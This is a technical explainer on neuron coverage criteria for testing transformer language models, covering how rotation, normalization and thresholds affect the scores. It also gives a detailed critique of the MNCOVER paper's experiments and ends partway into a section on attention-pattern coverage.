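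They also found that the kurtosis of each token's vector was far above 3. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when extreme values are common. When they randomly rotated the same vectors, it fell almost exactly to 3, so the extreme values depend on the particular axes the model uses to store its vectors.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values. The values persisted when they replaced layer normalization with an RMSNorm that had a single gain for all coordinates. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they randomly rotated the trained model's weights. The loss, about 3.02, changed by much less than it does between training runs with different random starts. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. Both performed as well as the ordinary model, and their residual streams had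 a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

The remaining cause they suspected was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight and therefore depends on the choice of axes. They did not consider this proved. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, provides good evidence for it in a small model. A model with 12 million parameters did not develop special axes when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

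Testers measure the model they have, whose axes are not random, and this answers the purely mathematical objection to coverage. The experiments raise another objection. If the special axes are a side effect of Adam and models without them predict equally well, a coordinate that passes its threshold may reflect the training algorithm more than how the model responded to the text.

A better approach is to choose the axes from data. For each layer, Ashkboos and colleagues run calibration texts through the model and compute the directions along which the vectors are largest on average. When the stream rotates, these directions rotate with it, so KMNC measured along them would stay the same. SNAC would still depend on which end of each axis the tester calls positive. The directions also depend on the calibration texts, and a direction with large values may not influence the prediction.

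### Neurons with a nonlinearity of their own

The rotation argument doesn't apply to the hidden neurons of the feed-forward network. GELU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes changes what the network computes. For example, if two hidden neurons have inputs 1 and −1, GELU turns them into 0.84 and −0.16. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which GELU turns into 1.30 and 0. Rotating these back gives 0.92 and −0.92 instead of the original 0.84 and −0.16.

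GELU also fixes the scale of these neurons, because doubling its input does not exactly double its output. LLaMA's feed-forward network instead computes each hidden activation by multiplying a nonlinear value by a linear one. Changing the sign of both the linear value's weights and the neuron's outgoing weights reverses the activation's sign but leaves the predictions unchanged, so whether the activation is above or below zero is arbitrary.

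The outputs of the attention heads have no fixed axes, even in BERT. A head only averages value vectors over tokens, and another matrix multiplication follows. Multiplying a head's value weights and biases by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix, and the matching part of the output projection by its inverse, therefore leaves the model's predictions unchanged. For example, multiplying the value weights and biases by 10 and dividing that part of the output projection by 10 makes all 64 head outputs ten times as large. With a fixed threshold, NC on these units therefore depends on a scale that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

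Ren and colleagues count 5,376 units in each layer of BERT-base. The 3,072 hidden neurons among them have fixed axes, but the 768 head outputs do not. Zhou and colleagues count only outputs of attention and feed-forward parts. These are coordinates of the residual stream, so none has its own nonlinearity. Criteria based on single neurons are best justified in the hidden layer.

Even there, one neuron may not stand for one behaviour, because neurons often respond to several unrelated features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains. If a hidden neuron responds to both negation and city names, a test suite full of city names covers it even if the suite contains no negation. Finer bins don't solve this, since both features may produce the same activations. A tester could count features that another algorithm extracts from the activations,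 but would then have to show that the algorithm finds the right ones.

GELU also complicates the idea of an active neuron. Many image classifiers use ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for every negative input, so an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the next layer. GELU outputs small negative values for negative inputs, so a neuron that counts as inactive can still affect the next layer. At a threshold of zero, an input of 0.1 counts as active because it gives 0.05, while an input of −0.75 counts as inactive because it gives −0.17, even though that output is about three times as large in absolute value. Dividing the output range into bins helps only partly, because inputs of −0.25 and −1.5 both give −0.10 and fall into the same bin.

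A GELU output also never falls below about −0.17. If a neuron comes close to that floor on the training data, practically no test can push it lower and cover the lower half of its NBC score. Averaging over tokens seems to reduce this problem, since the average comes near the floor only when the outputs for most tokens do. Ren and colleagues measured an NBC of 49.6% and a SNAC of 49.9% on BERT, which implies that about as many neurons fell below their training minimum as rose above their maximum.

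### What normalization removes

Layer normalization turns (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into the same vector. The first has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.82, the second a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.2, and both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned gain and shift. If NC is measured before normalization with a threshold of 5, none of the first vector's values count as activated and all of the second's do, although the next part of a GPT-2-style model receives the same input for both.

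In such a model the difference in size still matters later, because the residual stream keeps the original vectors. If the next part adds (2, 0, −2) to both, the first becomes (3, 2, 1), which reverses the order of its coordinates, while the second becomes (12, 20, 28) and hardly changes direction. Later layers have more difficulty changing the direction of large vectors, and a criterion that ignored size entirely would miss this difference. BERT normalizes the sum itself, so its residual stream does not keep the original size.

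Normalization makes fixed thresholds arbitrary more directly. Adding 10 to each of the 768 output biases in one of BERT's feed-forward parts raises every coordinate of the sum by 10. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean, so all later activations stay the same. If the 768 outputs used to lie between −1 and 1, they now lie between 9 and 11, and their coverage is 100% at any threshold below 9. Subtracting 10 instead would make it 0% at any threshold above −9. Changing the attention part's output biases in the same way affects another 768 units, and the two groups together make up 29% of the units that Ren and colleagues count in a layer.

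The scale of a layer normalization's output can also be changed with almost no effect on the model's predictions. If we multiply the normalization's gain and shift by 10, divide the next sublayer's input weights by 10, and multiply its output weights and biases by 10, everything that enters the next normalization becomes ten times as large. That normalization then removes the factor, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. This works in BERT and, with corresponding changes, in GPT-2.

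Criteria differ in how they respond when all the coordinates of a layer undergo the same change:

| Criterion | Adding a constant | Multiplying by 10 | Rotating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC with a fixed threshold | can change | can change | can change |
| NC after rescaling the layer to 0–1 | same | same | can change |
| KMNC, NBC and SNAC | same | same | can change |
| TKNC | same | same | can change |
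| NLC | same | 100 times as large | can change |
| Frobenius norm of the covariances | same | 100 times as large | same |

KMNC, NBC and SNAC remain stable when a neuron's activations shift or stretch, because they use the neuron's activation range on the training data, which shifts and stretches too. The table assumes that the tester measures that range again after the change.

In Ren and colleagues' description, NLC+ already uses the Frobenius norm to decide whether a new input counts, so a rotation would not affect which inputs it keeps. But a rotation can change the final score if that score is still the sum of absolute values.

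NC with a threshold of zero has another problem on normalized vectors. For each input, subtracting the mean makes some coordinates positive, unless all of them are equal. Suppose each coordinate is positive for half of the inputs, independently from one input to the next. Coverage then grows with the number of inputs as it does with the number of tokens under the maximum rule. Ten inputs would cover 99.9% of the coordinates, leaving fewer than one of BERT-base's 768 uncovered on average. Another 5,000 texts could hardly raise the score, however varied they were.

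A higher threshold delays this. If the coordinates were independent and normally distributed, each would exceed two standard deviations on 2.3% of the inputs, and 100 inputs would cover about 90% of the coordinates. At three standard deviations, 5,000 inputs would cover 99.9%. Real activations are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly coverage can rise when a coordinate needs to exceed the threshold just once. The learned shift can make a coordinate much harder or easier to cover. A coordinate with a gain of 0.1 and a shift of −0.5 becomes positive only when its normalized value exceeds 5, so it may stay uncovered whatever inputs the tester tries. With a shift of +0.5, the first input would probably cover it.

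### One extreme coordinate

DeepXplore's rescaling protects NC from a change in a layer's overall scale, but it makes the score depend on the most extreme value in the layer. For each input, an activation *v* becomes

$$v'=\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

Suppose 767 coordinates fill the range from −1 to 1 and one coordinate is −10. The lowest of the 767 scales to (−1 + 10)/(1 + 10) = 0.82, so all of them are above 0.8. If the extreme coordinate is +10 instead, the highest of the 767 scales to (1 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.18, so all of them are below 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, a single text gives 99.9% coverage in the first case and 0.1% in the second. If the same coordinate is this extreme on every text, adding more texts barely changes the coverage.

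In LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm, the sign of such a coordinate is arbitrary. Flipping it throughout the model leaves the predictions unchanged, but rescaled coverage could jump from one of these extremes to the other. The flip is a special case of an orthogonal change, and it doesn't require moving the gains because each gain multiplies only its own coordinate. BERT lacks this exact symmetry because layer normalization subtracts the mean over all coordinates.

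Elhage and colleagues found extreme coordinates, so this problem is not just theoretical, although they measured how many coordinates ever become extreme, not whether the same ones do so on every text. The learned gains in BERT can also cause the problem, since a coordinate with a much higher gain than the rest will often be the largest or smallest in its vector. Whether rescaling then distorts coverage depends on which vectors the tester counts. Ren and colleagues do not state whether they rescale activations within a layer, so it is unclear whether this affects their scores.

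In TKNC, a coordinate that is always large and positive permanently takes one of the places among the *k* most active neurons, which leaves fewer for the rest. Scores published by Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. They used *k* = 10 and 1,500 ordinary queries, which gives 15,000 places in each layer. TKNC was 6% on the attention outputs of Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 4,608 residual coordinates, so on average only about 280 coordinates per layer ever ranked in the top 10. In Meta's much smaller OPT-125M, about 610 of 768 did. A small group of persistently large coordinates would explain Gemma's low score, but Zhou and colleagues do not report which coordinates filled the places, so other explanations remain possible.

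Covariance criteria depend on how much the extreme coordinate varies, not on its average size. If 767 of 768 uncorrelated coordinates have a variance of 1 and the other has a variance of 400, that one coordinate contributes 34% of the sum of absolute covariances and 99.5% of the squared Frobenius norm. So although the Frobenius norm doesn't change under rotation, it can end up measuring little besides a single coordinate.

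KMNC treats each neuron separately, so an extreme value in one neuron does not distort the coverage of the others. However, a single extreme training value can stretch a neuron's own range. If a neuron normally ranges from −1 to 1 but reached 10 once during training, ten equal bins are each 1.1 wide, and all its ordinary values fall into the first two. The other eight bins stay empty unless a test produces another unusually large value. Replacing the minimum and maximum with percentiles, such as the 1st and the 99th, would reduce this problem but put some ordinary training values outside the range.

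### Thresholds do not transfer between models

Zhou and colleagues had to set a different NC threshold for each of their four models, which they attributed to differences in model size and activation function. They chose the thresholds empirically. They also measured NLC, which needs no threshold and so allows a rough check on how much the activations themselves differ. The table shows their results for attention outputs on the 1,500 ordinary queries. The last column divides NLC by the number of layers and by the number of covariance entries per layer. This assumes that the published values are plain sums, as their size suggests.

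| Model | NC threshold | NC | NLC as published | Average absolute covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.1 | 37% | 2,428 | 0.0003 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.25 | 51% | 6.1 million | 0.011 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.75 | 53% | 20.4 million | 0.022 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50 | 30% | 89 billion | 91 |

Covariances grow with the square of the activations, so their square root is the right quantity to compare with the thresholds. It is about 500 times as large for Gemma as for OPT, and Gemma's threshold is also 500 times as high. The calculation is too rough to expect such close agreement, but the result supports the view that the thresholds mainly compensate for the scale of the activations. Nearly every neuron in Gemma would probably count as covered at OPT's threshold of 0.1, while hardly any in OPT would at Gemma's threshold of 50.

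Ren and colleagues applied the same thresholds to all their models. At a threshold of 0.75, NC was 37.1% on Llama-2, 70.1% on T5 and 83.0% on BERT. At 0.25, most of the difference disappeared, with scores of 96.6%, 99.1% and 100%. The scores at 0.75 therefore don't show that the texts tested BERT more than twice as thoroughly as Llama-2.

A single activation threshold may not suit every layer, even within one model. Zhou and colleagues recorded each neuron's highest activation in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that both the mean and the variance of these maxima grow with depth. A plausible reason is that, in models that leave the residual stream unnormalized, the stream accumulates contributions, so later layers must add larger ones to change its direction. Suppose activations are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in an early layer and 5 in a late one. A threshold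 of 1 is then two standard deviations above the mean in the early layer but only 0.2 in the late one, so a neuron exceeds it on 2.3% of inputs in the early layer and 42% in the late one, even if both layers respond to the inputs with equal variety.

A tester can avoid most of this by setting a separate threshold for each neuron, for instance at the value it exceeds on 1% of a reference set. All neurons then start with the same chance of being active, whatever their scale or layer. SNAC sets each threshold at the neuron's maximum on the training data, which makes the result depend on a single extreme input. Setting thresholds this way requires running the model on the reference set, but a percentile needs only a sample of the training data and is less sensitive than a maximum to the size of that sample.

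Neither Ren and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues directly tested how rotation, normalization or extreme coordinates affect coverage. Their results show that scores depend on the threshold and the model, but the link to these mechanisms is an inference. Researchers could test it directly with little effort. They could shift the output biases of BERT or rotate LLaMA, confirm that all predictions stay the same, and score the same test suites before and after. Any change in the scores or in the ranking of the suites would come from the choice of coordinates alone.

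## How does mask neuron coverage test BERT and RoBERTa, and what did it find?

Mask neuron coverage (MNCOVER) is a coverage criterion for transformers that classify text. Sekhon and colleagues published it in July 2022 in the Findings volume of NAACL, a conference on computational linguistics. MNCOVER counts value bins as KMNC does, so the scale of the activations does not affect it, but its scores still depend on the axes used to describe the token vectors.

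Mask neuron coverage is mainly meant to thin out the test suites generated by CheckList, a tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020. CheckList fills templates with different words or alters existing sentences, and checks whether the model's predictions are as expected. For example, replacing one person's name with another should not change the prediction for a film review. CheckList can quickly produce thousands of tests, but many of them are alike. Sekhon and colleagues give the examples "I liked the cabin crew", "We like this food", "I liked this aircraft" and "The customer service was exceptional". In their illustration, the sentences about the food and the aircraft activate the same attention units as the one about the cabin crew, so a tester can drop both.

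Harel-Canada and colleagues noted that researchers working on neuron coverage implicitly assume that raising it improves a test suite. Filtering tests by coverage requires the further assumption that a test is of no use if it doesn't raise coverage.

### Bins for tokens and pairs of tokens

MNCOVER's units are the entries of token vectors and the attention weights, and it counts each one separately at each position. It divides the range of values each unit took in training into *B* equal bins. For a given text, each unit's value at each position falls into one of these bins, unless it is outside that range.

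Let *w*(*T*) be the number of token-vector bins that at least one text in suite *T* reaches, and *a*(*T*) the same number for attention weights. With *w*ₐₗₗ and *a*ₐₗₗ as the total numbers of bins, the basic criterion, which has no masks, is

$$\mathrm{COVER}(T)=\frac{w(T)+\lambda\,a(T)}{w_{\mathrm{all}}+\lambda\,a_{\mathrm{all}}}$$

The scaling factor λ sets how much the attention bins contribute to the score. At a maximum length of 128 tokens, BERT-base has almost twice as many attention weights as token-vector entries, so with λ = 1 attention accounts for 65% of the possible score. Attention weights and token-vector entries would contribute equally at a λ of about 0.54. Sekhon and colleagues report λ = 1 and ten bins for one of their four experiments, and give neither value for the others.

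A text reaches at most one bin per unit, so it can raise COVER by at most 1/*B*, or 10 percentage points with ten bins.

### Two learned masks

Counting every unit takes a lot of computation, and many units have little to do with the model's task. Sekhon and colleagues therefore restrict the count to words that matter for the predictions and pairs of words that matter together. The word mask holds a 0 or a 1 for each word in the vocabulary, and the pair mask holds one for each pair of words. A word has the same mask value in every sentence, so "kind" counts as equally important in "a kind film" and "kind of dull".

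To learn the masks, they insert an extra layer between the model's embeddings and its first transformer layer. They freeze the model's own parameters and train only the new layer. For a token *i* with embedding *x*ᵢ, let *N*(*i*) be the tokens in the same text that the pair mask links to it. The new layer mixes their embeddings into that of token *i* and multiplies the result by the token's word mask *m*ᵢ:

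$$e_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}x_jW\Big)\qquad\qquad z_i=m_i\,e_i$$

*W* is a learned matrix. If *m*ᵢ is 0, the model receives a vector of zeros in place of the word.

During training, each mask entry has a probability *p* of being 1, and a standard approximation (Gumbel-Softmax) lets the training algorithm adjust *p* even though the entry itself is 0 or 1. The loss has four parts:

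$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(f(x),\hat y\big)+\beta_s\lVert M_A\rVert_1+\beta_w\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M_W\,\|\,\tfrac12\big)+\beta_a\,\mathrm{KL}\big(M_A\,\|\,\tfrac12\big)$$

The first part penalises any difference between the original model's prediction *f*(*x*) and the prediction *ŷ* with the new layer in place. The second penalises every link in the pair mask *M*_A. The last two pull the probabilities in the word mask *M*_W and the pair mask towards ½, where a word or pair is as likely to be kept as masked. All three β are 0.001.

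This loss does not exclude unimportant words from the count. If a word has no effect on the prediction, only the pull towards 0.5 acts on its probability, which settles there. For an irrelevant pair, the penalty on links also applies. With equal β, the pair's probability settles at about 0.27, the solution of 1 + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 0. Sekhon and colleagues do not explain how they turn probabilities into zeros and ones when measuring coverage. If they draw them at random, about half of the irrelevant words and a quarter of the irrelevant pairs would still count.

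The pair mask is also very large for the available data. A vocabulary of 30,000 has 900 million ordered pairs. The SST-2 training set used in the study has about 67,000 labelled phrases from film reviews, with an average of about ten words each. Even if no pair repeated, these phrases would contain roughly 10 million ordered pairs, about 1% of the total. Every other entry would keep its starting value, because the loss only involves pairs that occur in a text. CheckList's sentiment tests are mostly about airlines, so many of their pairs are probably untrained.

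With the new layer in place, BERT gave the same prediction as before on 99.31% of the SST-2 test set and 99.77% of a set of question pairs. RoBERTa did so on 97.36% and 99.66%. The masks therefore remove little that the models need, but these figures don't show whether the masks remove much, because a layer that kept every word and mixed in nothing would leave every prediction unchanged.

Once trained, the masks decide which bins count. Let *w*ₘ(*T*) be the number of token-vector bins that an important word reaches in at least one text, and *a*ₘ(*T*) the number of attention bins that an important pair reaches. The final criterion is

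$$\mathrm{MNCOVER}(T)=\frac{w_m(T)+\lambda\,a_m(T)}{w_{\mathrm{all}}+\lambda\,a_{\mathrm{all}}}$$

One pair mask applies to every head in every layer, but its training only measured whether mixing two embeddings before the first layer helps. A pair that is unimportant there could still matter in a later head.

### Three words and two bins

Suppose a model has one layer with one attention head, and each token's vector has a single entry. The sentence "Not so bad" then has three token-vector entries and nine attention weights. In this example, the entries range from −1 to 1 on the training data and the attention weights from 0 to 1. Two bins per unit split them at 0 and at 0.5, which gives 6 + 18 = 24 bins. The masks mark "not", "bad" and "good" as important, along with the pairs "not"–"bad" and "not"–"good" in both directions. The model produces these values for three test sentences:

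| Sentence | Entries | Attention from word 1 | From word 2 | From word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not so bad | 0.6, −0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Not too bad | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Not so good | 0.6, −0.2, −0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

"Not so bad" puts each of the twelve units into one of its two bins, so COVER is 12/24 = 50% with λ = 1. Any other three-word sentence would also score 50% on its own, as long as its values stay within the training range. MNCOVER counts only the entries for "not" and "bad" and the two attention weights between them, so it is 4/24 = 17%.

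"Not too bad" reaches two new bins, because the entry for "too" is positive and "too" gives "bad" an attention weight above 0.5. COVER rises to 14/24, or 58%. MNCOVER stays at 17% because both bins involve "too", which the masks leave out. A tester would therefore keep this sentence when filtering with COVER but discard it when filtering with MNCOVER.

"Not so good" also reaches two new bins, because the entry at position 3 is now negative and the attention weight from "not" to the word there has dropped below 0.5. Both bins involve important words, so COVER rises to 16/24 = 67% and MNCOVER to 6/24 = 25%. If the middle word were always unimportant, MNCOVER could never exceed 8/24 = 33%, because the denominator still contains all 24 bins.

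### Filtering CheckList tests

In their main experiment, Sekhon and colleagues used 23 kinds of CheckList test, which they call transformations, on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on SST-2. They began with 1,500 tests per transformation and discarded each test that did not raise the suite's coverage by a set threshold, repeating this for ten thresholds. For each transformation, they report the highest and mean failure rates across the ten filtered suites. The failure rate is the share of tests in which the model violates the expected behaviour.

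The paper's headline gains are increases in the highest rate. The table shows them next to the gains in the mean rate, all in percentage points relative to the unfiltered suite.

| Tests and model | Best threshold: COVER | Best threshold: MNCOVER | Mean: COVER | Mean: MNCOVER | Average cut in size with MNCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | +13.51 | +13.78 | +1.10 | +1.55 | 63.6% |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | +6.68 | +7.29 | −1.77 | −1.85 | 63.0% |
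| Question pairs, BERT | +5.96 | +6.15 | −0.96 | −0.33 | 88.9% |

(For the mean of COVER on RoBERTa, the paper prints −1.10, but its individual rows average −1.77.)

The masks make little difference. MNCOVER beats COVER by 0.27, 0.61 and 0.19 points at the best threshold, and the two shrink the test suites by almost the same amount. Most of any benefit must therefore come from the basic bins.

Two transformations account for 8.1 of BERT's 13.78 points. The median gain over the 23 transformations is only 3.27 points, and on RoBERTa it is 1.55. The following rows are for MNCOVER on BERT:

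| Transformation | Failure rate, all tests | Highest of ten | Mean of ten | Cut in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change names | 5.14% | 100% | 16.86% | 62.84% |
| Add negative phrases | 6.80% | 99.34% | 19.16% | 75.99% |
| "Used to, but now" | 29.87% | 53.30% | 46.75% | 84.61% |
| Question and answer: no | 85.20% | 86.22% | 77.16% | 83.12% |
| Add random URLs and handles | 15.40% | 17.86% | 11.56% | 87.60% |

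The 100% failure rate for changed names cannot come from a suite that is 62.84% smaller than the original. Only 5.14% of the original tests fail, so a suite in which every test fails must be at least 94.86% smaller. The same arithmetic rules out the published combination of failure rate and size in 7 of the 23 rows for BERT. The published cut in size is probably an average over the ten thresholds. The 63% cut in tests and the rise of almost 14 points in failure rate reported for MNCOVER therefore do not describe the same suites.

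The mean of 16.86% for changed names also depends heavily on one tiny suite. If one of the ten suites has a failure rate of 100%, the other nine average 7.6%, not far above the original 5.14%.

"Used to, but now" shows the largest gain in the mean, at 16.88 points. However, the paper gives identical COVER results for BERT and RoBERTa on this transformation, with a highest rate of 53.30% and a mean of 46.27%, although their unfiltered failure rates are 29.87% and 52.73%, so one row may be a copying error. Without this transformation, BERT's average gain in the mean falls from 1.55 to 0.85 points. It falls to −0.27 if the two transformations with the tiny suites are also left out.

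The sizes of the filtered suites are also strange. COVER shrank the suites for BERT and RoBERTa by the same percentage, to two decimal places, in 16 of the 23 transformations, and in the other seven the percentages differed by at most 0.2 points. Two models with different weights and tokenizers should not have the same number of redundant tests so consistently. Sekhon and colleagues do not comment on this. Perhaps they chose the thresholds to get suites of particular sizes, or perhaps the number of near-identical sentences in each suite affects the reduction far more than the model does.

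The question-pair experiment used 200 tests for each of nine transformations from CheckList's suite for Quora questions, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same. The model had been trained on a different collection of paraphrases. Filtering removed 88.9% of the tests, leaving about 22 per transformation on average. In two transformations, every test failed before filtering, so filtering could not raise the failure rate. In another, which changes the location in both questions to the same new one, the failure rate fell from 5% to 0% at all ten thresholds. Filtering therefore removed every failing test for that transformation, although the paper's abstract says that it retains them.

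### Random subsets and the order of the tests

The experiment does not compare the filtered suites with random subsets of the same size. A random subset has the same expected failure rate as the full suite, so the full suite's rate is a fair baseline for the filtered suites' mean failure rate across thresholds. Against that baseline, MNCOVER does slightly better than chance on BERT and slightly worse on RoBERTa and the question pairs.

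The unfiltered failure rate is not a fair baseline for the best of ten thresholds, because the highest of ten random results is also above average. Suppose 10% of a suite's tests fail and a tester draws ten random subsets of 100 tests. The highest failure rate among them will be about 15% on average, or about 26% if each subset has only 10 tests. These figures are not exact for the filtered suites, which overlap and differ in size, but luck alone could produce gains as large as the typical ones in the paper. A comparison with random subsets of matching sizes would need no further runs of the model, because each test's result is already known.

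The outcome also depends on the order in which the filter processes the tests. Suppose test A reaches bins 1 and 2, test B reaches bins 2 and 3, and test C reaches all three. In the order A, B, C, the filter keeps A and B and discards C. If C comes first, the filter keeps only C. Both orders cover all three bins, but if C is the only test that fails, the failure rate of the kept tests is 0% in the first order and 100% in the second.

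With a threshold of zero, the final coverage is the same whatever the order of the tests, because the filter only discards tests whose bins earlier tests have reached. With a higher threshold, even the final coverage can vary, because two tests that each fall just short of the threshold are both discarded, although together they might have passed it. Sekhon and colleagues plot coverage for shuffled and unshuffled tests in another experiment, but they do not report how the order affects failure rates. Repeating the filtering with several random orders would show how much each gain depends on the order.

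### More failures or more faults?

Filtering only removes tests, so it cannot reveal a fault that the full suite missed. At best, the smaller suite finds all the same faults, and the failure rate does not measure whether it does.

Suppose 100 tests contain ten failures. Nine have the same cause, perhaps a name that the model treats as negative, and one comes from misreading a double negation. One filter keeps 20 tests, including eight of the failures caused by the name, for a failure rate of 40%. Another also keeps 20 tests, but includes only one failure of each kind, for a rate of 10%. The second suite has the lower failure rate, yet it exposes both faults instead of one. A filter that removes redundant tests should also remove redundant failures, so it could lower the failure rate while working as designed.

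CheckList tests generated from one template often fail for the same reason. For example, BERT fails 97.93% of the tests in which a negated neutral sentence should remain neutral. Nearly all of these failures probably occur because SST-2 has only positive and negative labels, so the model never learned a neutral class. Filtering raised the failure rate to 100%, but the tester learns nothing new from this 2.07-point gain.

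A better measure would count distinct causes of failure. Testers could group failures by template and by the words involved, then check how many groups remain after filtering. They could also retrain the model on one failing test from each group and see which other failures disappear.

### The same coverage with fewer tests

In another experiment, Sekhon and colleagues generated tests for RoBERTa from the training set, with the same transformations, and plotted coverage against the number of tests with and without filtering. They report how many tests filtering saves, but the text and the caption of the graph give opposite numbers:

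| Threshold given in the text | "Reduction" in the text | "Reduction" in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.17% | 28.83% |
| 0.0001 | 45.94% | 54.06% |
| 0.001 | 28.52% | 71.48% |
| 0.01 | 11.33% | 88.67% |
| 0.1 | 2.83% | 97.17% |

Each pair adds up to 100%, so one number must be the share of tests removed and the other the share kept. The paper notes that a higher threshold discards more tests, so the share removed must rise with the threshold. The numbers in the caption do rise, so those in the text must be the shares kept. At a threshold of zero, filtering removed 28.83% of the tests, not 71.17%.

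The thresholds are also doubtful. With ten bins, a text can raise coverage by 0.1 only if it reaches a new bin in every unit of the model, including units at positions that only the longest texts have. Hardly any test could do that, yet 2.83% of tests supposedly did. The graph's legend lists smaller thresholds, from 0.000001 to 0.001, which are more plausible. A model of this size has about 36 million bins, so a threshold of 0.001 requires about 36,000 new bins, and 0.000001 requires about 36.

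At a threshold of zero, the filter discards only tests that add no new bins, so the filtered suite necessarily has the same coverage as the full one. The experiment found that 28.83% of the generated tests were redundant in this sense. The other 71.17% each reached at least one new bin, which is unsurprising because even a five-token sentence has 5 × 768 × 13 = 49,920 token-vector entries that could reach one, before counting attention.

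### Comparing the rounds of Dynabench

Sekhon and colleagues also used MNCOVER to compare existing test sets. Dynabench is a platform on which people write examples that are meant to fool the current model. Its task here is natural language inference, which means judging whether one text follows from another. The data came in three rounds of increasing difficulty, with test sets called A1, A2 and A3. They measured MNCOVER on a large RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds, with ten bins:

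| Test set | MNCOVER |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.175 |
| A2 | 0.179 |
| A3 | 0.181 |
| A1 and A2 | 0.182 |
| A1, A2 and A3 | 0.185 |

They interpret the rising values for the combined sets as evidence that each round adds new kinds of input. But adding tests can never lower MNCOVER, so the combined sets had to score at least as high as the separate ones. The size of the combined scores is more informative because it shows how much the sets overlap. A1 and A2 together cover 0.182, so they must share 0.175 + 0.179 − 0.182 = 0.172, which means A1 had already reached 96% of the bins that A2 reaches. Adding A3 raises coverage by only 0.003.

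Another 1,000 examples from the first round would probably also have reached a few new bins. Without this comparison, we cannot tell whether the gain of 0.007 from A2 comes from a new kind of example or just from having more examples. The separate scores rise with the difficulty of the rounds, but only by 0.006 in total. Longer texts could cause this rise, since they reach positions that shorter ones don't have, and the paper does not compare text lengths.

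### Choosing additional training data

In the remaining experiment, the only one to include random selection, Sekhon and colleagues used coverage to choose altered sentences to add to BERT's training data (data augmentation). Their search takes a training sentence and applies two random changes from a list of 16, such as swapping in a synonym, changing a number or deleting a character. If coverage rises and the meaning stays similar enough, as measured by the cosine similarity of the two texts, it keeps the new sentence and moves on to the next training sentence. Otherwise, it tries a new pair of changes on the same sentence, up to a fixed number of attempts.

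They then retrained the model with the additional sentences:

| Training data | SST-2 accuracy | Question-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.22% | 90.91% |
| With random additions | 90.45% | 90.96% |
| With additions chosen by MNCOVER | 90.41% | 91.03% |

The random and chosen sets were the same size, with 6,541 sentences for SST-2 and 14,005 for the question pairs. The paper concludes that MNCOVER can improve accuracy on both datasets. However, adding the random sets also improved accuracy on both, by slightly more than the chosen set on SST-2 and slightly less on the question pairs.

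None of these differences is convincing. The standard SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so a difference of 0.04 points is less than one sentence. Even the gain over the original training data, about 0.2 points, is well below the standard error of about 0.7 points for an accuracy of 90% on this set. Comparing two models on the same sentences is more precise than that standard error suggests, but retraining with a different random start often changes accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The paper does not report how much the results vary between runs.

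### Later work

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments. Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to April 2025, describe how MNCOVER works and list it as the only criterion designed for transformers. They do not include LeCov from 2024, perhaps because they excluded preprints with fewer than ten citations.

Ren and colleagues did not include MNCOVER among the seven criteria they compared, and their review overlooks it by stating that earlier work had tried coverage criteria for language tasks only on recurrent networks, an older type of model. Their experiments do have the kind of control that the filtering experiment lacks, because they compare inputs that cause errors with harmless altered inputs, and coverage-guided mutation with random mutation at the same number of generated texts. Nobody has yet applied those controls to a criterion that uses MNCOVER's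 separate positions, attention bins or masks.

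## What can coverage of attention heads and attention patterns show?

MNCOVER puts single attention weights into bins, but a tester could also measure how widely an attention head spreads its attention over a sentence, the vector it outputs, or its queries, keys and values. Each choice misses some changes that the others would detect.

### The same output from two attention patterns

Suppose a text has three tokens with the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Each row of the first matrix below is one way for a token to distribute its attention over the three:

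$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4&0.2\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

With ten bins, every weight falls into a different bin in one pattern than in the other, but the head outputs the same vector for both. The head affects the rest of the model only through this vector, so the predictions are the same too.

In long texts, a different set of attention weights can always give the same head output. A head in BERT-base outputs 64 numbers, and the weights must sum to 1, which makes 65 linear conditions on the weights. With 66 or more tokens, there are more weights than conditions, so another set of positive weights gives the same output. Brunner and colleagues made this kind of argument in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020). BERT may never produce the alternative weights, however, because it computes weights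 from queries and keys, which restricts the values they can take.

A common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention is the entropy of the weights, −Σ *a* log₂ *a*. It is 0 if one token receives all the attention and log₂ *n* if *n* tokens receive equal shares. The next table adds two cases to the example:

| Attention weights | First value vector | Entropy | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
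| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | (1, 0) | 1.52 bits | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | (1, 0) | 0.92 bits | (0.5, 0.5) |
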